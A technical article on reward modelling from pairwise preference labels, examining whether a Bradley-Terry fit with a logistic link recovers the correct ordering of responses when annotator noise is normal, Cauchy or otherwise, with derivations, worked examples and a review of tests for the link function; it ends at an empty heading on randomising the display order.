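# Learning a reward ordering from preference labels without assuming logistic noise

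## Reward models and the noise they assume

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for better responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), companies train a reward model on human judgments and then use its scores to shape a large language model's behaviour. In most cases, annotators judge by picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. Annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so turning their picks into scores requires an assumption about how they err. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of picking the better response rises along a logistic curve as the gap in quality grows. If annotators err in some other way, the scores may be wrong, and it matters whether the errors affect only the size of the scores or also the ranking of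 the responses.

### Training on comparisons

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score well with the reward model.

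*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference comparison in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The annotator prefers the first, and the dataset records that preference but not its strength.

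The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a score $r_\theta(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the pair costs 0.31; if it scores one point lower, 1.31. Minimising this loss is the same as maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model, that is, picking the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The shorthand for it below is "the Bradley-Terry fit". It remains the standard: *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes current pipelines in just these terms.

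The assumed logistic curve matters more in reward modelling than in the settings the Bradley-Terry model came from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models met in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model on average. With such data, one can measure directly how often one contestant beats another. In a reward-modelling dataset, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so one cannot measure how often it would be preferred to another. The network has to pool information across pairs, and the logistic curve governs how it does so.

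In the third step the policy $\pi$ maximises its average score minus a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that came out of the first step:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that without the penalty, the policy drifts to degenerate text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. A simpler use of a reward model is to sample several responses and keep the one with the top score. This depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the penalised objective also depends on their sizes because it trades reward off against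 the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets from comparisons to a policy without a separate reward model. Rawat's derivation starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

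$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Substituting that difference into the loss above gives an expression in the policy's probabilities, which ordinary supervised training can minimise. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, and the policy gives one response twice the probability that the reference model does and another response half. The implied reward difference is $0.1\times\log 4$, about 0.14, and the implied chance that an annotator picks the first response is 53.5%. DPO removes the separate reward model but still assumes the logistic curve, so it can fail in the same ways when that curve is wrong.

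### Where the logistic curve comes from

The usual justification is random utility. Each response has a true reward, and the annotator perceives that reward plus some random noise and picks whichever total is higher. Write $\Delta$ for the reward difference, the true reward of response A minus that of response B, and $\varepsilon_A$, $\varepsilon_B$ for the two noise terms. Then

$$P(\text{A wins})=P(\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A<\Delta)=F(\Delta),$$

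where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference, the curve that gives the probability of a value below any given point. An assumption about noise is therefore an assumption about the shape of $F$, and the other way round.

The logistic shape follows if each noise term is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values, such as a river's highest level in a year. Its cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-t})$ and its density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, works through the integral in full. Fix A's noise at $t$. Response A wins if B's noise falls below $t+\Delta$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})$. Averaging over $t$,

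$$P(\text{A wins})=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}(1+e^{-\Delta})\big)\,dt .$$

The substitution $u=e^{-t}$ turns this integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du$, which equals $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, the logistic function of $\Delta$. Since $\Delta=r_A-r_B$, this is the same as $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$, a common form of the Bradley-Terry model in which each response wins with probability proportional to its strength, $e^r$.

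If the Gumbel noise has spread $b$ instead of 1, the same steps give a choice probability of $\sigma(\Delta/b)$. Doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so fitted rewards are measured in units of annotator noise.

The noise can be interpreted in two ways. In the interpretation Sun and colleagues describe, each annotator adds a personal bias to each response and then chooses deterministically, so the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. In the other, the randomness arises when an annotator compares the responses, and the same formula follows. Both interpretations assume that annotators err around the true reward, so no choice of noise curve accounts for a response that misleads most of them.

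*Logit* (2009), a chapter of the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, credits Luce with deriving the formula in 1959 from axioms about choice probabilities, and Marley with linking it to Gumbel noise. It attributes the formula's popularity to its closed form and ease of interpretation. Those are good reasons to use a model, but they are not evidence that annotators choose the way the formula assumes.

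### Normal noise, and where the curves part

In an older model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, each of two stimuli produces a normally distributed impression, and people report the stronger one. The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal, so $F$ becomes $\Phi$, the cumulative normal curve. This is called the Thurstone or probit model. McFadden's survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) lists two other options. Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values far more often than normal noise, gives an arctangent curve. Uniform noise gives a straight line between probabilities 0 and 1.

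A fair comparison first puts the curves on the same scale. The logistic curve has slope $1/4$ at zero. The normal curve has slope $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.399, so stretching it to $\Phi(0.627\,\Delta)$ gives it the logistic slope, and $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(\pi\Delta/4)$ does the same for the Cauchy case. The chance that the annotator picks the better response is then:

| Reward difference | Logistic (Gumbel noise) | Probit (normal noise) | Arctangent (Cauchy noise) |
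|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.5% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 90.2% |

The logistic and probit curves are practically the same on close pairs. At a reward difference of 1, it would take about 64,000 labels for the gap between them to reach two standard errors, while at a difference of 4 it would take about 500. The curves differ much more in how often they imply annotators get easy pairs wrong. At a difference of 6, the logistic curve implies one wrong label in about 400, the probit curve one in about 12,000, and the arctangent curve one in 15.

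The tails matter for fitting because labels that the curve makes nearly impossible have a strong effect on a maximum likelihood fit. A wrong label on a pair with a fitted difference of 6 adds 6.0 to the logistic loss and 9.4 to the probit loss. The gap widens for larger differences, since the logistic loss grows roughly in proportion to the difference and the probit loss roughly with its square. Annotators do mislabel easy pairs. Someone who clicks at random on one pair in twenty picks the better response at most 97.5% of the time, however obvious the choice, but the logistic and probit curves both approach 100%.

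The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the noise has the same spread on every pair. Random utility models do not require this. In a probit model that Heckman sets out, people differ in how they weigh the options' features, so the variance of the noise difference grows with the distance between the two options' features. The noise would be small for two near-identical summaries and large for two very different essays.

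### What a fit can recover

The *link function* $F$ is the increasing curve that maps a reward difference to the probability that the annotator chooses the better response. The logistic link maps a difference of 1 to a probability of 73.1%.

The *ordering* of responses is which of any two has the higher true reward, regardless of by how much. Rewards of 0, 1 and 5 for three responses give the same ordering as rewards of 0, 1 and 2. When the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the response's features, it also has a *direction*, which is the list of weights up to a positive scale factor. Weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on politeness have the same direction as weights of 4 and 2, but not as weights of 1 and 2. The direction determines the ordering of all responses and the rate at which accuracy trades off against politeness.

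A quantity is *identified* if the label probabilities determine it uniquely. The absolute level of a reward is never identified because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every choice probability unchanged. Zeng and colleagues get a unique reward only by fixing the value of one reference response. If the link function is unknown, the exact size of reward differences is not identified either. For example, if annotators pick A over B 73.1% of the time, the reward difference on the matched scale is 1.00 under the logistic link, 0.98 under the probit and 1.13 under the arctangent, but A has the higher reward under all three.

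An estimator is *consistent* for a quantity if it converges to that quantity as the number of labels grows. Suppose two responses have a true reward difference of 4 and the noise is Cauchy, so that annotators pick the better response 90.2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry estimate of the difference converges to 2.2 rather than 4, so it is inconsistent for the difference, but it still orders the two responses correctly. When one reward function must fit many pairs, these errors in size have to be reconciled with each other, and it is less clear that the ordering will be correct.

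The *convergence rate* describes how fast the estimation error shrinks as the number of labels $n$ grows. At the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, halving the error takes four times as many labels. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove a rate of $n^{-1/3}$ for an estimator that recovers the direction under weak assumptions, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. They give a rate of $n^{-1/k}$ for the best earlier estimators of comparable generality, where $k$ is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error at that rate takes about a thousand times as many labels, and a language model's internal state has thousands of features.

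*Efficiency loss* is the number of extra labels an estimator needs to match the precision of the Bradley-Terry fit when the noise is logistic. If the Bradley-Terry fit reaches some precision with 10,000 labels and a more cautious estimator needs 13,000, the loss is 3,000 labels, or 30%. Some loss is expected because a correct assumption adds information. In simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), maximum likelihood with a logistic link had the smaller bias in most cases when the noise was logistic, and an estimator that left the noise distribution open had the smaller bias when it was not. These simulations compare bias, so they show the direction of the trade-off but not how many extra labels are needed. In the logistic fit's favour, its estimates of the weights on the items' features stayed unbiased even when the noise was not logistic.

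Econometricians have studied this tradeoff for half a century, in settings such as commuters choosing between car and bus. Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, introduced an estimator that looks for the weights that predict the most choices correctly and needs no formula for the noise. McFadden's survey a year later noted that the method is robust to the shape of the link function but cannot in general be efficient. Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, kept maximum likelihood but estimated the noise distribution together with the weights, and others followed with estimators based on ranks and on smoothing. These methods mostly estimated short lists of weights. Work from 2025 on applied the same ideas to language models, where the unknown is a neural network. Aouad and colleagues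 apply Manski's idea to reward models, while Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, trains policies directly, as DPO does, with the link function left unknown. Kallus still assumes that every pair shares one link function, whatever its shape, whereas Aouad and colleagues assume only that the better response in each pair wins more than half the time.

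## Checking whether a Bradley-Terry fit can get the ordering wrong

A wrong link function causes errors in the size of score differences. When one set of scores has to fit many compared pairs, these errors can also put responses in the wrong order. Whether that happens depends largely on which pairs of responses annotators compare.

### Where the fit settles

Suppose the reward is linear. Write $x$ for the difference in features between the two responses in a pair, $\beta$ for the true weights, and $p(x)$ for the probability that annotators choose the first response. With unlimited labels, the Bradley-Terry fit picks the weights $b$ that maximise

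$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(x)\log\sigma(b\cdot x)+(1-p(x))\log(1-\sigma(b\cdot x))\big].$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, and that of $\log(1-\sigma(z))$ is $-\sigma(z)$. Setting the gradient to zero therefore gives $p(1-\sigma)-(1-p)\sigma$ inside the expectation, which simplifies to $p-\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(p(x)-\sigma(b\cdot x)\big)\,x\big]=0.$$

So the fit only has to make the prediction errors, weighted by each feature difference, average to zero. It doesn't have to match the choice probability on any particular pair. The objective is concave, so the solution is unique unless some feature is redundant. If the link function is logistic, that solution is $\beta$. Otherwise it is the Bradley-Terry model under which the observed choices are most likely, and the equation doesn't guarantee that this model ranks responses correctly.

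Collecting more labels does not correct the error caused by a wrong link function. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, prove that the fit's squared error around this limit falls in proportion to $1/k$ for $k$ labels per pair, whether or not the model is true. A narrow confidence interval is therefore not evidence that the link function is right.

The same equation holds for a neural reward model once we replace $x$ with the gradient of the model's fitted reward difference, although training may stop at a local solution.

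### Round-robin comparisons

The first case where the ordering survives is a round robin, in which every item meets every other equally often. Give each item its own score $r_i$. The moment condition then says that each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$. Adding a dummy match of each item against itself, worth half a win on both sides, gives

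$$\sum_j \sigma(r_i-r_j)=\tfrac12+\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every item, so items with higher fitted scores have more total wins. If all pairs share one link function $F$, the right side equals $\sum_j F(u_i-u_j)$, where $u_i$ is the true reward, and this also increases with $u_i$. Total wins and fitted scores therefore both follow the true order, whatever the shape of $F$.

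The argument carries over to reward models if both responses to a prompt are independent draws from the same language model and the reward model is flexible enough to give any response any score. The fit then makes each response's predicted win rate against a random draw from that language model equal to its actual win rate, so the fitted reward increases with the win rate. Under the common-link assumption, this gives the correct order. Real datasets often don't sample pairs this way. Some pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, and others keep only the best and worst of several samples. A network of limited size also cannot score every response freely.

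Without the common-link assumption, a Bradley-Terry fit can get the ordering wrong even when every pair is compared equally often. Suppose annotators prefer A to both B and C 51% of the time, perhaps because A is hard to judge, and prefer B to C 99% of the time. The better response wins most of the time on every pair, so the median assumption holds. But if each pair is compared once, A wins 1.02 comparisons on average and B wins 1.48, so the fit ranks B first.

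The guarantee also depends on fitting by maximum likelihood. Spectral ranking, another way to fit the Bradley-Terry model, treats the comparisons as a random walk from losers to winners and scores each item by how much time the walk spends there. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, construct round robins in which this method ranks two items in the opposite order from their total wins. With $n$ items, a departure from the Bradley-Terry model of order $n^{-1/2}$ is enough to cause this.

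### Normally distributed features

The second case concerns linear rewards. If the feature differences follow a multivariate normal distribution, the fit recovers the right direction under any common link. The proof uses Stein's lemma. For a normal vector $x$ with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and a smooth function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,x]=\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)].$$

In one dimension with unit variance, this follows from integration by parts, because the normal density satisfies $\varphi'(t)=-t\varphi(t)$. In preference data, the mean is zero if the two responses are put in random order.

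Apply the lemma to both halves of the moment condition. The true choice probability is $F(\beta\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $f(\beta\cdot x)\,\beta$ with $f=F'$. The prediction is $\sigma(b\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $\sigma'(b\cdot x)\,b$. The condition becomes

$$\Sigma\beta\;\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\cdot x)]=\Sigma b\;\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(b\cdot x)],$$

and cancelling $\Sigma$ leaves

$$b=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\cdot x)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(b\cdot x)]}\;\beta .$$

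Both expectations are positive, so $b$ is a positive multiple of $\beta$, and the wrong link changes only the scale of the weights.

Ruud published a result of this kind for discrete-choice models in 1983, and Li and Duan generalised it in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989). Their argument needs only that the average of $b\cdot x$, among pairs with the same true reward difference $\beta\cdot x$, is proportional to that difference. Elliptical distributions, whose density contours are ellipsoids, have this property. Replacing the prediction $b\cdot x$ of any candidate $b$ with that average cannot raise the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality, because the logistic loss is convex and the label depends on $x$ only through $\beta\cdot x$. That average is a multiple of $\beta\cdot x$, so some multiple of $\beta$ has an expected loss no higher than that of $b$.

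I would not count on this for reward models without checking the features.

Many features of text take only two values, such as whether a response contains code or refuses the request, and their distributions are far from elliptical. The noise also has to follow the same link for every pair. Suppose the true reward weighs accuracy and technical detail equally, and the differences in the two features are independent standard normal variables. Annotators choose correctly when the responses differ by less than 1 in detail, and do barely better than guessing when they differ by more. By Stein's lemma, $b$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[p(x)\,x]$, which is about $(0.238,\ 0.073)$. The fit therefore gives detail less than a third of the weight it gives accuracy. If one response is two units better than another on detail and one unit worse on accuracy, it has the higher true reward, but the fit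 ranks it lower.

### Four items and three comparisons

Outside these cases, a Bradley-Terry fit can get the order wrong even when every pair shares one well-behaved link. Suppose four responses to a prompt have true rewards A = 2, B = 1.9, C = 1 and D = 0, and each comparison has normal noise with standard deviation 1. Annotators then choose the better response with probability $\Phi(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in true reward. They compare A with C, C with D, and B with D any number of times, but never A with B.

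| Pair | True reward difference | First response wins | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | 84.1% | 1.668 |
| C and D | 1 | 84.1% | 1.668 |
| B and D | 1.9 | 97.1% | 3.521 |
| A and B (never compared) | 0.1 | 54.0% | −0.185 |

The Bradley-Terry fit turns each probability into its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It places A above D by 1.668 + 1.668 = 3.336 and B above D by 3.521, so B is above A by 0.185. It predicts that annotators would choose B over A 54.6% of the time, but they would actually choose A over B 54.0% of the time.

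Normal noise has lighter tails than logistic noise, so it produces fewer mistakes on easy pairs, and the fit overestimates the reward gap behind the 97.1% win rate. This inflates B's position, which comes from one lopsided win, but not A's, which comes from two moderate wins. The same mistake occurs for any true reward for B between about 1.82 and 2.

Heavy-tailed noise causes the opposite mistake, and a larger one. With standard Cauchy noise, a reward difference of 1 gives a 75% win rate, and the fit ranks B above A only if B beats D more than 90% of the time, which requires B's true reward to be above 3.08. If B's true reward is 3, annotators would prefer B to A 75% of the time, but the fit still ranks A first.

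In the normal example, the fit reproduces all three observed probabilities exactly, so a goodness-of-fit check would find no problem. Adding the same constant to all four scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities, which leaves three free parameters to match three probabilities.

If the link function is unknown, the three probabilities do not identify the order of A and B. They are equally consistent with normal noise, under which A is better, and with logistic noise, under which B is better, so a better estimator would not solve the problem. If we assume a common link, we can rank B above C, because both were compared with D and B won more often. The median assumption alone does not justify that ranking.

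Kallus gives a sufficient condition for identification. It requires triples of responses for which all three pairs can occur in the data, with reward differences that cover the whole range finely enough. Suppose two reward functions explain the same choices under different links, so that some increasing function $m$ converts one's reward differences into the other's. If the reward differences between the first and second responses in a triple and between the second and third are $u$ and $v$, the difference between the first and third is $u+v$. Differences add in this way under both reward functions, so $m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v)$. An increasing function that satisfies this equation is multiplication by a constant, so the two reward functions agree up to scale. The four-item example has no triple with all three pairs compared, so $m$ need not be linear.

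About 630 labels comparing A with B directly are enough to settle their order, because they put A's expected share of wins two standard errors above one half. If annotators then compare all four pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit also gets the order right, with A ahead by 0.13.

### Testing whether the model holds

The fourth comparison also makes the model testable, because it closes a loop. Under the Bradley-Terry model, logits are reward differences, so they must sum to zero around any loop of comparisons. Going from A to C to D to B and back to A, they sum to −0.34. This sum would reach two standard errors only with about 1,850 labels on each of the four pairs, many more than the 630 labels on one pair needed to determine the order. A test of the model can therefore miss a departure from Bradley-Terry that is large enough to reverse a ranking.

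Makur and Singh's two papers develop formal tests for data with many items. The 2024 test checks whether any Bradley-Terry model could have produced the comparisons. The 2025 test checks the same for a generalized Thurstone model, which has one score per item and any link function $F$ that the user specifies in advance. The theory behind the 2025 test requires $\log F$ to be strongly concave over the relevant range. The logistic and normal curves meet that requirement, but the arctangent curve meets it only for pairs with similar scores.

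The 2025 test splits each pair's labels in half, fits the scores on one half and checks the predictions on the other. Let $k'$ be the number of labels a pair has in the second half, $Z$ the number of those that item $i$ won, and $\hat F$ the predicted probability that it wins. The statistic is

$$T=\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left[\frac{Z(Z-1)}{k'(k'-1)}+\hat F^2-2\hat F\,\frac{Z}{k'}\right].$$

Each term has expected value $(p-\hat F)^2$, the squared prediction error. The first part estimates $p^2$ from how often two labels on the same pair both favour item $i$. Squaring the observed share would overestimate $p^2$ on average. For example, with one label on an evenly matched pair, the squared share is 0 or 1 and averages 0.5, but $p^2$ is 0.25. At least two labels must remain after the split, so only pairs with three or more labels count. The 2024 statistic estimates $p^2$ the same way but doesn't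 split the data, so it needs only two labels per pair.

Makur and Singh measure departure from the Bradley-Terry model by, roughly, the typical gap between the true choice probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. In a round robin of $n$ items with $k$ labels per pair, the smallest gap a test can detect scales as $(nk)^{-1/2}$, and no test can improve on that rate. Quadrupling the labels per pair halves this gap. The theory doesn't give the constant, so in practice they simulate data from many Bradley-Terry models and reject the Bradley-Terry assumption if the test statistic from the real data exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

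The 2024 test rejected the model for most time windows in one-day cricket between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017. The model fitted American football much better over short windows, but failed over long ones. Neither result is much evidence about the link function, because cricket teams have a marked home advantage and football teams change over the years. Similar effects can occur in preference labels, since annotators may favour whichever response comes first and their guidelines may change during a project.

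The closest test on language-model data uses votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Makur and Singh took the chatbots with the most votes, dropped pairs with fewer than 30 comparisons, and repeated the test over many random splits. The test statistic exceeded its threshold in about 10% of splits for small groups of chatbots and about 60% for a group of 21, compared with the 5% expected if the Bradley-Terry model were true. The splits reuse the same votes, so they are not independent evidence, but the model looks wrong for the larger group.

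The normal link also fitted the larger group poorly, which suggests that the poor fit has a cause other than the logistic link. One chatbot may be better at code and another at poetry, in which case a single score per chatbot could not explain the votes under any link. The test also took into account which answer came first, so a preference for the first position would count as a departure from the model. The scores are for whole chatbots rather than individual responses.

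### Estimating the link from the data

Another approach is to estimate the link function and see whether predictions improve. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the link function as an increasing curve of any shape. He compares the resulting model with a Bradley-Terry model on held-out pairs, over 1,000 random splits of each dataset. Both models minimise squared error in these experiments, so the baseline is not quite the maximum likelihood fit.

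The real data come from a season each of Premier League football (20 teams), Major League Baseball (30 teams) and men's professional tennis (457 players). With 90% of pairs used for training, the averages were:

| Data | Squared error, logistic link | Squared error, estimated link | Kendall's tau, logistic link | Kendall's tau, estimated link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.0881 | 0.0889 | 0.410 | 0.424 |
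| Baseball | 0.0641 | 0.0643 | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| Tennis | 0.2543 | 0.2529 | 0.189 | 0.193 |

Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between the predicted and observed order, improved in all three sports, but this does not show that the logistic link had been getting the order wrong. Yamasaki ran the same comparison on synthetic data, where the true link is known. With 25 players and 25 matches per pair, tau rose by about 0.012 both when the noise was Cauchy and when it was logistic, in which case the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right. The estimated curve can have flat stretches, which lead the model to predict ties on pairs that are hard to predict, and Yamasaki suggests that the gain comes from these ties.

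The squared error of the predicted probabilities is more informative. On synthetic data with many players or many matches, estimating the link function reduced this error when the noise was Cauchy but not when it was logistic. With little data, it reduced the error in both cases, because the Bradley-Terry fit was overconfident and the estimated link made its predictions less extreme.

By that standard, football and baseball give no sign of a wrong link, since estimating the link did not reduce the error when data were most plentiful. The tennis result is harder to interpret. Estimating the link cut the error from 0.40 to 0.34 when 30% of the pairs were available for training, and Yamasaki suggests a wrong link as a possible reason. But only 2,522 of 104,196 possible pairings took place, and both models had larger errors, even with 90% of the pairs, than the maximum of 0.25 from forecasting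 50% for every match. Overfitting therefore seems a likelier explanation.

### When each pair has one label

In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each pair has one label and each response appears in one pair. Both of Makur and Singh's statistics are then zero because no pair qualifies for inclusion, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change this. If every response has its own score, a Bradley-Terry model can match any choice probabilities on a set of unconnected pairs. The model is testable only if the network restricts the rewards, and a failed test could then be due to either those restrictions or the logistic link.

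Collecting a small set of repeated labels avoids this problem. Makur and Singh show that their guarantee still holds when the comparisons fall into unconnected groups, as they do when annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Each group must contain a loop of comparisons, which requires at least three responses per prompt, and each pair needs three labels. With four responses to each of 300 prompts, labeling all six pairs three times takes 5,400 labels. The test would be crude because, when each response is compared with only a few others, the guarantee covers typical probability errors above some multiple of $k^{-1/2}$, and adding prompts does not lower that bound.

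A calibration check needs only one label per pair. For held-out pairs with a fitted reward difference near 2, the logistic link predicts that the favoured response wins 88.1% of the time, which can be compared with the observed win rate. With 2,000 such pairs, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. This check can expose a bad link, but it can't establish whether the ordering is right. In the four-item example, the fit is perfectly calibrated on every compared pair but still misorders A and B. With normally distributed features, the ordering can be perfect even when calibration is poor.

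A more direct check is to train one reward model with the logistic link and another with the normal link, then have annotators label, once each, the pairs of responses that the two models rank differently. In the four-item example, the only such pair would be A and B. Suppose the responses that the normal model ranks higher win 54% of 1,000 such comparisons. That is 2.5 standard errors above an even split, and good evidence that the logistic model has the worse ordering on those pairs. Random differences in training can also make two networks disagree, so it is better to train several with each link and keep only the pairs whose order depends on the link. The check relies on the median assumption and cannot find pairs that both models rank incorrectly.

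## Choosing what to recover and which noise assumption to make

What developers need to recover from preference labels depends on how they will use the learned reward. They need only the ordering to pick the best of several samples. To train a policy, they also need the relative sizes of the reward differences, and to predict how often annotators will choose one response over another, they need the link function as well. Recovering more requires a stronger noise assumption or richer data.

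### Same ordering, different policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference model produces equally often. Their true rewards are A = 2, B = 1.9 and C = 0. A reward model scores A and C correctly but gives B only 0.1. Its ordering is right, so keeping the top-scoring sample gives the same result as choosing by true reward. The policies differ, even when both have the same Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model (0.21):

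| Response | True reward | Fitted score | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 49.0% | 65.0% |
| B | 1.9 | 0.1 | 44.4% | 18.1% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6.6% | 16.9% |

The policy trained on the fitted scores produces the worst response two and a half times as often as the other policy. Its average true reward is 1.64, compared with 1.82 for the other policy and 1.30 for the reference model, so it gets about two thirds of the other policy's improvement. Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ can't fix this, because it scales all gaps between scores by the same factor. The gap between A and B is 19 times the gap between B and C in the fitted scores, but one nineteenth of it in the true rewards.

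A correct ordering guarantees that the policy's average true reward is no lower than the reference model's. The policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which rises with the fitted score. The gain in average true reward is the covariance, under the reference model, between this factor and the true reward. If the ordering is correct, the two rise together, so the covariance cannot be negative.

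Multiplying every reward by the same constant is harmless if developers fix the amount of divergence and let $\lambda$ adjust, which is how Kallus sets up the problem. Adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt is also harmless. But the scale must be the same for all prompts, or the policy will use too much of the allowed divergence on prompts where the fit exaggerates the differences between rewards.

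Calibrated probabilities matter for other purposes, such as forecasting how often users would prefer a new model's answers or finding pairs in which neither answer is clearly preferred.

### Letting the link absorb the scale

If the goal is a policy, it is possible to fit one to the labels without knowing either the link function or $\lambda$. For a candidate policy $\pi_\theta$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_0$, define the index

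$$t_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}.$$

Suppose that some setting $\theta^*$ of the network gives exactly the best policy within the divergence budget. By the formula behind DPO, the true reward difference is then $\lambda^* t_{\theta^*}$, where $\lambda^*$ is the penalty weight that matches the budget. If every pair shares the link $F$, annotators choose $y_1$ with probability

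$$F(\lambda^* t_{\theta^*})=\Psi(t_{\theta^*}),\qquad \Psi(u)=F(\lambda^* u).$$

Since $F$ is already unknown, not knowing $\lambda^*$ does not make the problem harder. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the choice probability depends on the pair only through one number. The reduction lets developers apply binary-choice estimators directly to policies.

After fitting the index, a practitioner still has to rescale it to meet the budget. For a language model, Kallus suggests mixing the next-token scores of the fitted and reference models. Mixing them this way is only an approximation, because the correct token probabilities also depend on all the ways the text could continue.

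The reduction assumes that the network can represent the best policy. If it can't, the labels still follow a single-index model, but no choice of network weights produces the right index. Each estimator then converges to its own best approximation, and Kallus gives no guarantee about how good the resulting policy is.

### The common-link and median assumptions

For a pair $w$ of responses to the same prompt, let $\Delta(w)$ be the true reward of the first minus that of the second, and $p(w)$ the probability that annotators choose the first. The *common-link assumption* is that a single increasing function $F$ satisfies

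$$p(w)=F(\Delta(w))\quad\text{for every pair } w.$$

The *median assumption* is that

$$p(w)>\tfrac12 \text{ if } \Delta(w)>0,\qquad p(w)=\tfrac12 \text{ if } \Delta(w)=0,\qquad p(w)<\tfrac12 \text{ if } \Delta(w)<0.$$

In a random-utility model, an annotator chooses the first response when a noise term is smaller than $\Delta(w)$. The common-link assumption requires this noise to have the same distribution on every pair. The median assumption requires only that the noise has median zero on every pair, with some probability on values just above and just below zero. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) traces this assumption to the random-utility framework in Manski's 1975 paper.

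Neither assumption implies the other. Suppose annotators favour whichever response appears first, so that $F(\Delta)=\sigma(\Delta+0.405)$ on every pair, where $\Delta$ is the reward of the first response minus that of the second. The common-link assumption holds, but $F(0)$ is 60%. A response whose reward is 0.2 lower wins 55.1% of the time when it appears first, which violates the median assumption.

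Suppose instead that annotators choose the better of two short summaries 90% of the time when their rewards differ by 0.5, but the better of two long essays only 60% of the time when their rewards differ by 2. The median assumption holds, but no increasing link function can give the larger difference the lower probability.

Kallus calls the median assumption a strict generalisation of the common-link assumption. That is true if $F(0)=\tfrac12$, but an unrestricted link need not satisfy this condition.

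### Randomising the display order

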